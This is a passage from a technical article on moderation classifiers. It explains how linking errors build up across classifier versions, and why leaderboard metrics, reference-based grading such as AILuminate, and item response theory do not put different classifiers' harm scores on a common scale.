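After twenty links it would be about 0.09. (This assumes that the links neither stretch nor compress the scale near the threshold.)

In the earlier linking example, a standard error of 0.02 in the threshold corresponded to 0.35 percentage points in the share of comments flagged. After five such links, the standard error would be about 0.8 points. A site that meant to keep flagging 3% of comments could easily flag anywhere from 1.5% to 4.5%.

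Systematic errors grow faster than random ones, which partly cancel. If each link set the threshold 0.02 too high, it would be 0.10 too high after five links.

Operators can avoid most of the random error by linking each new version directly to the original scores. For example, an operator that saved the first version's anchor scores can run the sixth version on the same anchors and link the two versions in one step, with a standard error of about 0.02. An equipercentile chain that uses the same anchors throughout gives the same result, because the intermediate versions cancel out. The error grows when the operator draws new anchors for each link.

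Anchors become outdated, so the operator should also occasionally reset the threshold using fresh human labels. This removes the error that has built up over earlier links.

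## Why leaderboards do not supply a common scale

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks classifiers by their results on the same test data. It rates each classifier as a whole, so it doesn't show an operator who is changing vendors which score on the new classifier corresponds to 0.8 on the old one. The operator therefore can't use a leaderboard to avoid the work of relabeling texts and relinking classifiers.

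Most leaderboards of classifiers report accuracy, F1 or an area under a curve. Accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly. F1 leaves out the harmless texts that the classifier correctly ignores:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of harmful texts flagged, FP the number of harmless texts flagged, and FN the number of harmful texts missed. Accuracy and F1 measure a classifier's performance at a single threshold, usually 0.5. An area under a curve covers all thresholds but depends only on the order of the scores.

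Two classifiers can have the same F1 and make very different errors. These invented results come from a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, with both thresholds at 0.5:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts flagged | 700 | 950 |
| Harmful texts missed | 300 | 50 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 50 | 425 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 42.5% |

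On the earlier site, where 200 of the 10,000 daily comments are harmful, A would wrongly flag 490 comments a day and B would wrongly flag 4,165. Because so few comments are harmful, their F1 scores would fall and no longer be equal, at 0.34 for A and 0.08 for B.

### F1 at the usual threshold

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) tests safety classifiers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, and examines how F1 changes with the threshold for three models. F1 for the guard models ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. The threshold made little difference for Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model. A leaderboard that uses a threshold of 0.5 for all three therefore understates the F1 that the two guard models can reach, and some of the F1 gaps between models come from the choice of threshold.

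The peak also suggests that the two guards' scores are too low on this benchmark. With calibrated probabilities, F1 is highest at a threshold equal to half the best F1, so a classifier whose best F1 is 0.8 should peak at 0.4. A threshold of 0.1 may not suit other sites, because two of the benchmark's three parts have about as many harmful texts as harmless ones. A site where harm is rarer would generally need a higher threshold to get its best F1.

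For their main ranking, Tasawong and colleagues avoided thresholds by using the area under the precision–recall curve. Some commercial services return only levels, such as 0 to 7, so they converted the levels to numbers. Any rising series of numbers would have given the same result. Azure (80.0 out of 100 on general English prompts) can therefore appear in the same table as ShieldGemma 2B (83.1), although Azure returns a severity level and ShieldGemma a probability. The table compares the two classifiers without putting their scores on a common scale.

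Even the ranking depends on the test data. The smallest PolyGuard model was 8 points ahead of ShieldGemma 2B on the general English prompts, but 12 points behind on English prompts asking for content that breaks local taboos.

### Accuracy and the direction of error

*Safety-Flag* combines seven safety benchmarks into one test of about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. Every general-purpose model answers the same question, whether to flag the item or not. In a balanced test like this,

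accuracy = 1 − (false-alarm rate + miss rate) / 2

so a classifier with 10% false alarms and 30% misses has the same accuracy as one with 30% false alarms and 10% misses. The results for four of the models show how much this matters:

| Model | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
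| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma are only two points apart in accuracy, but Gemma flags almost five times as many harmless items. OLMo and Llama are both weak on accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't show that OLMo misses more than half of the harmful items while Llama flags 85% of the harmless ones.

The same study shows that a model's scores can change meaning while its accuracy stays the same. Fitting one temperature to each general-purpose model changed what a score of 0.9 meant and cut the model's calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but it changed none of the model's decisions.

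### Ranks and rescaled results

Some people turn leaderboard results into a scale by using each classifier's rank. Others rescale the results so that the worst entry gets 0 and the best gets 1. Both numbers depend on who else is in the table. Suppose four classifiers have the F1s below, and then either a strong or a weak competitor joins them:

| Classifier | F1 | Original rank and rescaled result | With a new entrant at 0.95 | With a new entrant at 0.50 |
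|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1st, 1.00 | 2nd, 0.80 | 1st, 1.00 |
| B | 0.85 | 2nd, 0.75 | 3rd, 0.60 | 2nd, 0.88 |
| C | 0.80 | 3rd, 0.50 | 4th, 0.40 | 3rd, 0.75 |
| D | 0.70 | 4th, 0.00 | 5th, 0.00 | 4th, 0.50 |

A buyer who requires a rescaled result of at least 0.7 would originally accept A and B. Adding the strong entrant would disqualify B, while adding the weak one would qualify C, even though none of the four classifiers has changed. Ranks can also change without a new entrant, as they did on HELM when Google updated Perspective.

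### Grading against a reference system

A leaderboard can avoid much of this problem by comparing every entry with one reference system. The best-developed example is AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons. AILuminate grades chatbots, but a leaderboard of classifiers could use the same method. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) also grades chatbots, combining five evaluations of how well they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

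Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe how it works. The benchmark sends each chatbot prompts designed to draw out harmful responses in 12 categories, and a group of language models judges which responses break the rules. The chatbot's score is the percentage that do. To find the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores. A chatbot's grade depends on its own score divided by the reference score, except that the top grade has a fixed limit:

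| Grade | Rule | If the reference score is 2% | If the reference score is 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violations | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference | Up to 1% | Up to 0.4% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 1% to 3% | 0.4% to 1.2% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 3% to 6% | 1.2% to 2.4% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 6% or more | 2.4% or more |

The reference makes the grades less sensitive to the other entries. A new chatbot can't change another system's grade unless it is a small open model that scores well enough to change the reference. The grades would also stay the same with a harder set of prompts if it raised every system's violation rate by the same factor.

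The grades don't stay fixed over time. If better small models lowered the reference violation rate from 2% to 0.8%, a chatbot with 1.5% violations would drop from Good to Fair even though its behavior hadn't changed. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve and intend this to raise the standard. That is a reasonable way to encourage progress, but it means a Good from one year isn't equivalent to a Good from another. MLCommons requires publishers to label results from retired versions of the benchmark as obsolete.

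Grading against a reference also leaves some of the judges' bias in the grades. The judges in AILuminate often mistake safe responses for violations, and Ghosh and colleagues say that this matters much less for the grades because the reference has the same bias. The bias would cancel if it multiplied both scores by the same number, but false alarms mostly add to them. Suppose a chatbot really breaks the rules in 1% of responses and the reference in 2%, so the chatbot should be graded Very Good. If the judges also count 2% of safe responses as violations, the scores become about 3% and 4%, and the grade falls to Good. A perfectly safe chatbot would score 2%, so it could not be graded Excellent.

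When the reference is very safe, chance can also change the grades. According to MLCommons, the official test has 12,000 private prompts. A reference score of 0.2% would mean 24 violations, and with a different set of prompts it could easily have been 15. A chatbot with 24 violations would be graded Good against a reference with 24 and Fair against a reference with 15. AILuminate also gives a grade for each hazard. If the prompts were spread evenly over the 12 hazards, the reference would have about two violations in each, and one more or one fewer could change a grade.

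In its first results, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* graded two models from the French company Mistral Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their output. This suggests that the filter worked at the setting tested, but it doesn't show what the filter's scores mean or what effect a different threshold would have.

A leaderboard that compared classifiers with a reference classifier would have the same limitation. A classifier might raise half as many false alarms as the reference when both have a threshold of 0.5, but twice as many when both have a threshold of 0.9. Each ratio compares the two scales at only one point, and an operator needs to compare them across their full range to convert scores.

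### The choice of reference

The choice of reference can matter a great deal. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied leaderboards on which a language-model judge compares each chatbot's answers with those of one reference model. They had five judges make over 850,000 comparisons among 22 chatbots, and tried each chatbot as the reference. They measured how well each resulting ranking agreed with a ranking based on human votes, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement.

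For each judge, the gap between the best and worst reference was 0.18 to 0.31. When the judges compared every pair of chatbots directly, without a reference, the gap between the best and worst judge was 0.18. So the choice of reference mattered at least as much as the choice of judge, although leaderboard designers usually give the reference much less thought.

Chatbots in the middle of the ranking made more informative references than the strongest and weakest ones. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 22, beat every other chatbot on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts could not help rank the others.

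These results compare chatbots by which gives the better answer, so they don't apply directly to AILuminate, which counts violations instead of wins. But a leaderboard that compared classifiers with a reference would face a similar problem, because a reference that scores nearly every text at 0 or 1 would provide little information about the texts in between, where operators set their thresholds.

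### Item response theory for benchmarks

Defenders of leaderboards can fairly reply that item response theory (IRT) can put results from different benchmarks on one scale, treating each AI model as an examinee and each prompt as a question. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied IRT to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. They extended the Rasch model by letting items differ in how sharply they separate stronger language models from weaker ones.

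The method can compare models that answered different items. Suppose one model passes 80% of easy items with a difficulty of −1, and another passes 50% of hard items with a difficulty of 1. Under the simple Rasch model, the first has an ability of about 0.4 and the second an ability of 1, so the model with the lower pass rate is better. Ranks and rescaled results can't correct for this difference in difficulty.

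IRT also makes it possible to evaluate models with less testing. For several of the benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's full-benchmark result from only about ten items chosen to suit that model, which cut the amount of testing by 97% to 99%.

But they found that no single number could summarize a model's safety. One underlying ability explained 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful only in context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with correlations of about −0.7 between scores on the two kinds of test. A single safety score would therefore not separate caution from good judgment, much as accuracy does not separate false alarms from misses.

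Other work raises doubts about the estimates themselves. Benchmarks have many items and few models, whereas exams have thousands of candidates. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six popular benchmarks. The classical estimation methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, and faster methods could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

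Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also encountered this problem. They split their models into two halves and used the first half to find the 25 AdvBench items that separated models most sharply. With the usual method, those items kept only 28% of their estimated sharpness in the second half. Adding assumptions that ruled out extreme values raised this to 68%, so careful analysts can reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

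Small leads on a leaderboard are also fragile. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored models on five general benchmarks using only the items that least favored particular model families. The overall rankings barely changed, but on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the model pairs within one percentage point of each other swapped places. Random selections of the same number of items typically reversed only 11% to 25% of these pairs. The benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning rather than safety, but choosing a classifier because it leads by half a point would still be unwise.

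IRT scores can also change when new models are added, because the IRT equations don't fix the zero point or the unit of ability. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) sets the average ability of its 114 models to about 0 and the standard deviation to about 1, so an ability of 1 means about one standard deviation above the average of those 114 models. If analysts added many stronger models and refitted everything the same way, the old models' scores would fall. Analysts can prevent this by keeping the difficulties of the old items fixed.

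Linking two versions of a benchmark requires systems with results on both, and there are few of these. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) linked two versions of a measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, using the seven systems with results on both. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in the spacing of the scale would take about 31 systems. Linking classifiers is easier in this respect, because each text that both classifiers score is a data point, and an operator can collect thousands in a day.

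### Why ability is not harm

Even a perfect scale of classifier ability would not show which scores on two classifiers correspond. Suppose classifier A has an ability of 1.2 and classifier B an ability of 0.4, so A is better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. Squaring all of B's scores and its threshold would leave both abilities unchanged, but it would change which of B's scores corresponds to 0.8 on A. Finding that score requires treating the texts, rather than the classifiers, as the examinees, which is how two classifiers are linked.

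An item's difficulty doesn't measure the severity of its text, so difficulty can't supply the common scale either. A blunt call for genocide has very low difficulty because almost any classifier will flag it. A mild insult in code words may be much harder to detect, in which case a scale based on difficulty would rank it above the call for genocide.

### What leaderboards can offer

Leaderboards are useful for choosing which classifiers to try. No conversion can fix a classifier that ranks texts badly, so an operator should rule out such classifiers before working on links and thresholds. A detailed table can also show weaknesses on particular content. In Tasawong and colleagues' results, OpenAI's moderation endpoint scored 88.0 on general prompts in English but 78.3 on the same prompts in Southeast Asian languages. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* recommends the benchmark's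 grades for a broad overview and "approximate standings", but cautions against relying on them alone.

To support linking as well, a leaderboard would have to publish much more than a result for each classifier. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results item by item, which lets outsiders find faulty items and check whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Linking would require each classifier's unrounded score for every text in every harm category, not just a record of right and wrong answers, along with the text's human label and an identifier that lets users pair the scores. The leaderboard should also give the details that a score file for fusion would contain, such as the model version and the labelers' policy.

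Safety-Flag comes close to supplying a common scale. It releases each model's decision and confidence for every item, which together give a harm score, so anyone could use the release to link two of its models. But it has only about 700 harmless items, so a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate would depend on about seven of them. By the rule of thirty, the lowest rate it can measure well is about 4%. The link would also be based on a mixture of benchmark items, many of them unusually difficult, so it might not hold for ordinary comments.

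Publishing the texts would let vendors train on them, but a leaderboard could keep the texts secret and publish each text's scores under an anonymous identifier. Operators could then link any two classifiers in the table, but they couldn't read the texts on which the classifiers disagree. To link a classifier that isn't in the table, they would have to ask the leaderboard's staff to run it.
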